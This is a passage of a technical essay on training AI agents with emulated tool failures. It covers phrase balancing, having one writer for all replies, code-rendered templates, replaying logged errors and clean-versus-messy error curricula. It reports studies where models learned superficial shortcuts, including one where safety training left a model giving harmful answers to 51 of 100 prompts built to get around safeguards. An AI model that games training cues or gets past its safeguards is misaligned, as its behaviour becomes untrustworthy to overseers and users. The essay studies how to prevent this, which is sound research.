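| Plain rendering | The emulator's phrasing, tone and length | Templates tied to one cause |
| Replaying real messages | Invented wording | Details that don't fit the call, unrealistic recovery |

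### Balancing the phrases

A trainer balances a phrase by making it equally common under every cause and every right response. In the booking example, balancing "temporarily unavailable" would lower the accuracy of an agent that follows the phrase from 95 to 50 percent, even with a single emulator. Checking the status page would then earn far more reward than following the phrase.

A trainer could balance the phrase by discarding messages, but this would waste most of them. Among 1,000 transient and 1,000 permanent faults, only 50 transient ones lack the phrase and only 50 permanent ones contain it, so at most 200 of the 2,000 messages would remain. It is less wasteful to choose at random, in code, whether the next message should contain the phrase, and to have the emulator regenerate any message that doesn't match the choice.

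Balancing by cause alone can miss a cue. Suppose the agent should switch to the second payment tool in half of the permanent faults, and stop in the other half because there is no second tool. A phrase could appear in half of the transient faults and half of the permanent ones, but those permanent faults could be exactly the ones where the agent should switch tools.

Phrases that state the cause need different treatment. An agent needs "permission denied" to recognise a permission error, and spreading the phrase across other faults would make their messages false. If a phrase is weak evidence in real software, the trainer should match its real frequencies instead of making them equal.

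Balancing single phrases also fails to balance their combinations. Suppose messages for transient faults are either short with an apology or long without one, while messages for permanent faults are either long with an apology or short without one. Length and apologies can each be balanced across the two types, but together they always reveal whether a fault is transient or permanent. Twenty such yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, too many to balance.

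The main limit is that a trainer can balance only known cues. Wang, Chen and colleagues met a similar difficulty in safety training in *More is Less* (2025). They trained models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In one version, the preferred answer came from an existing dataset and the rejected one from the model itself. After training, the model gave fully harmful answers to 51 of 100 test prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

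They suspected that the model had learned superficial differences between the two sources, and tried removing three of them. The rate was 49 percent after they matched the answers' average length, 60 percent after they stripped out formatting and 53 percent after they matched relevance. With only 100 prompts, all of these changes could be due to chance. They tried each correction separately, so a combination might have worked. Some other difference may also have been responsible.

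For facts that a real server wouldn't know, such as how long an outage will last, a trainer can get around this limit by not giving them to the emulator. The emulator could still guess them from earlier failures in the conversation, so the trainer should hide those failures too.

### One writer for successes and failures

When code writes a tool's successful replies and a language model writes its failures, the agent can detect a failure from any sign that the model wrote the reply. NoisyAgent, the training method in *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), appears to allow this shortcut. Its training tools are programs, but a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model turns some of their replies into errors, truncated results or misleading data.

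The method still produced better agents on *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which adds disturbances to both the tools and the simulated users of two existing benchmarks. On its retail tasks, an 8-billion-parameter agent scored 36.4 percent when trained with NoisyAgent and 31.8 percent when trained with the same learning algorithm without noise. On food-delivery tasks, the scores were 21.5 and 16 percent. These gains don't show whether the agent also learned to recognise the Qwen model's writing.

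To remove this cue, the trainer can have the same emulator write every reply. Code runs the tool or selects a fault, then records the facts. The emulator turns each record into a reply, using the same prompt for successes and failures, so a false receipt should have the same style as a true one. This requires a model call for every reply. The emulator might also alter a value such as a booking number, so code should check that each reply keeps all the recorded values unchanged.

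An easier version uses one writer for all of a tool's replies. *Klear-AgentForge* (Klear Team, Kuaishou Technology, 2025) describes simulated tools that run on either fixed rules or language models. If a tool never switches between the two, its style identifies the tool but not the fault. The team didn't test whether this matters.

The closest evidence for common authorship again comes from safety training. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's preferred answers from a model's own rejected answers almost perfectly. After training on such pairs, Llama-2-7B had a harmful-answer rate of 53 percent. The rate was 10 percent when the model wrote both answers and a separate scoring model ranked them, and 25 percent when the scoring model picked both answers from a pool written by eleven models, so that authorship didn't determine which answer won.

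These results fit the idea that a difference in authorship encourages a shortcut, but they don't isolate that effect. In the best condition, the model also learned from its own writing, which may help for other reasons. No condition separated these explanations by having a different model write both answers.

Having one emulator write all of a tool's replies doesn't help the agent diagnose faults. The payment tool's emulator, for example, can still use "temporarily unavailable" mainly for brief outages, so the trainer also has to balance the emulator's phrases.

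### Letting code write the message

In plain rendering, the emulator chooses the fault and returns a short record, such as "outage, three calls", and code writes the message in the tool's own format. The booking agent might receive a 503 status code and the words "Service Unavailable", with no apology or advice. The emulator's tone can't affect the agent, and the trainer controls which facts the agent gets.

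However, the templates can become a new cue. Suppose the code prints "Service Unavailable" for permanent outages and "Request could not be completed" for transient ones. An agent that memorises the pairing is right every time, so the templates are a more reliable shortcut than the emulator's phrase. Adding templates doesn't help if each one is still used for only one kind of outage. The code should draw from the same set for both kinds, unless a real server would return different messages for them.

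Templates can also reveal silent faults if an injected receipt is laid out differently from the payment program's own receipts. The trainer can avoid this by skipping the payment and letting the program print its usual receipt.

Code could also standardise errors in deployment. Woo and colleagues note that a gateway between the agent and its tools could transform error messages as their own software does. If the same gateway processed errors in training and deployment, the agent would see the same style in both. But the gateway would first have to interpret the real errors, and the rules in Woo and colleagues' software matched only about a third of the loud errors in ToolMaze.

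### Replaying real errors

A trainer can collect error messages from working software instead of inventing them. *Agent-Reflex*, the most detailed example, ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool replies, of which 24,510 (about 14 percent) were errors. Many of these benchmarks use realistic tool servers, but all are test environments, so the log may not represent live services.

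A language model sorted the errors into eight families by their wording. An error could belong to more than one family, and the table shows each family's share of all matches.

| Family | Share (%) | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 33.6 | Retry with increasing pauses, then switch |
| Login or permission | 17.9 | Renew credentials or ask for access |
| Timeout | 14.7 | Check whether anything changed, then retry |
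| Missing resource | 10.5 | Check the identifier or search again |
| Invalid argument | 10.2 | Correct the call |
| General failure | 8.3 | Look for the cause before acting |
| Rate limit | 4.5 | Wait, or use another permitted provider |
| Network connection | 0.3 | Treat as temporary unless it recurs |

The team then built 557 simulated environments in which each tool reply had a 20 percent chance of being replaced with an error. It chose with equal probability among those of the eight families that the tool could plausibly return. The team departed from the logged frequencies to give the agent enough practice with rare errors. If every family suited every tool, network errors would rise from 0.3 to 12.5 percent of the faults, while server outages would fall from 33.6 to 12.5 percent.

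Balancing the faults would hardly change the overall need for retries. Server outages, timeouts, rate limits and network errors, which often call for a retry, make up 53.1 percent of the logged matches and would make up 50 percent of the balanced faults. Balancing matters more when a vague message could belong to several families, because the agent may then overestimate how likely the rare ones are.

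Balancing families also doesn't guarantee that phrases are balanced. Each family rightly keeps its characteristic wording, but the method doesn't check whether some incidental phrase predicts which errors will clear.

Faults with authentic wording can still behave unrealistically. The injector treats each reply independently, so an agent that repeats a call after an injected permission error gets the tool's normal reply 80 percent of the time. Real permission errors usually persist, and the team's own list includes a warning against an unchanged retry. The team also kept only disturbed tasks that had a verified recovery, so these tasks give the agent no practice at stopping when every possible approach fails.

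Logged messages may not fit the new call either. A missing-file error would look odd if it named a file the agent never requested. Replacing the name fixes this but turns the message into a template. *Agent-Reflex* inserts errors with a component it calls a renderer, but doesn't specify whether the renderer copies logged messages word for word.

The resulting agent, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 29.1 percent overall on *AgentNoiseBench*, compared with 12.3 percent for the untrained model. EnvScaler, which trains agents in simulated environments without this noise, scored 18.2 percent. NoisyAgent scored 25.9 percent according to its own paper.

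Much of the improvement comes from the agent becoming more capable. On the customer-service half of the benchmark, the success rate rose from 26.2 to 62.1 percent without tool noise and from 14.1 to 38.4 percent with it. Tool noise therefore reduced the untrained model's successes by 46 percent and the trained model's by 38 percent. On the other half, which covers deliveries, shops and travel, the reduction shrank from 71 to 46 percent. These comparisons are rough because the noisy tests use a stricter scoring rule.

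The training recipe also includes much more than injected errors. The team extracted written recovery advice from successful and failed attempts and used it to produce examples for the agent to imitate. During reinforcement learning, the same model, given the advice, scored each step the agent took without seeing it. Each ablation removes part of this supervision and lowers the scores. For instance, leaving out the examples of recovering midway through a failed attempt lowered the customer-service score, averaged over tool and user noise, from 45.9 to 41.3 percent.

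None of the ablations removes the injected errors. The team reports that varying the share of disturbed attempts during reinforcement learning made little difference, but gives no figures. It is therefore unclear how much the injected errors contributed.

A more detailed breakdown offers some evidence against a simple wording shortcut. Among the tool disturbances, the trained agent clearly beat both the untrained model and EnvScaler only on misleading and incomplete replies. It can't have handled these by memorising error messages, because the eight injected fault families contain only explicit errors. But the gains may come from the recovery examples, and the agent could still use shortcuts on explicit errors. To check, the team would need to reword those errors and compare the agent with one trained on emulated messages about the same faults.

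### Do cleaner errors teach faster?

Removing helpful wording from the faults could slow learning, because reinforcement learning can reward the right response only if the model sometimes tries it. Five of the six open models that Woo and colleagues tested usually failed to retry after a temporary error in an ordinary tool reply.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, made tool error messages more informative, which raised scores by more than 20 points on tasks with missing information or missing tools. The tools normally returned vague messages such as "No available route", but the improved version reported an invalid airport code, which suggested that the agent should look up the right one. The messages concerned problems with the agent's calls and tasks, not outages.

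A trainer could use informative errors early and replace them with messier ones later. Lu and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After learning to format its calls, the model trained with informative errors for two stages and ordinary ones for a final stage. Its average score rose from 32 to 36.92 percent in that last stage, with gains on all four kinds of task. The switch evidently did no lasting harm, but the improvement may just reflect extra training, because the study had no comparison agent that kept training with informative errors. The study also didn't test for shortcuts.

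In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) added suggestions and extra information to about half of the opportunities for feedback in training, then tested agents without them. Scores rose by an average of 2.82 points across two model sizes and three learning algorithms. But on tasks where the user had left out necessary information, scores fell by 2 to 7 points for all three smaller agents and for none of the larger ones. The researchers suspect that the hints made agents too ready to act when they should have asked for clarification.

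In another test, Yuan and colleagues asked a trained agent to predict what a file tool would return. As training went on, the agent assigned more probability to the enriched reply, even though the ordinary tool never produces it. They interpret this as useful knowledge the agent had absorbed. The result also shows that an agent can learn to expect its training environment's style of reply, although the test didn't measure whether this affected its actions.

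They also found that training became unstable when attempts at the same task received different versions of the hints. A trainer who randomises error messages should therefore vary them only between GRPO groups, as when using several emulators.

No experiment here tests whether switching to messier errors removes a shortcut learned from clean ones, but the timing of the switch could matter. If the booking agent still checks the status page in 20 percent of its attempts, about 83 percent of groups of eight contain at least one check that GRPO can reinforce once the phrase stops working. If a long period of clean errors has reduced checking to 1 percent, only about 8 percent of groups do. The trainer should therefore introduce messier errors while the agent still checks regularly, even if its score with clean errors is still rising.
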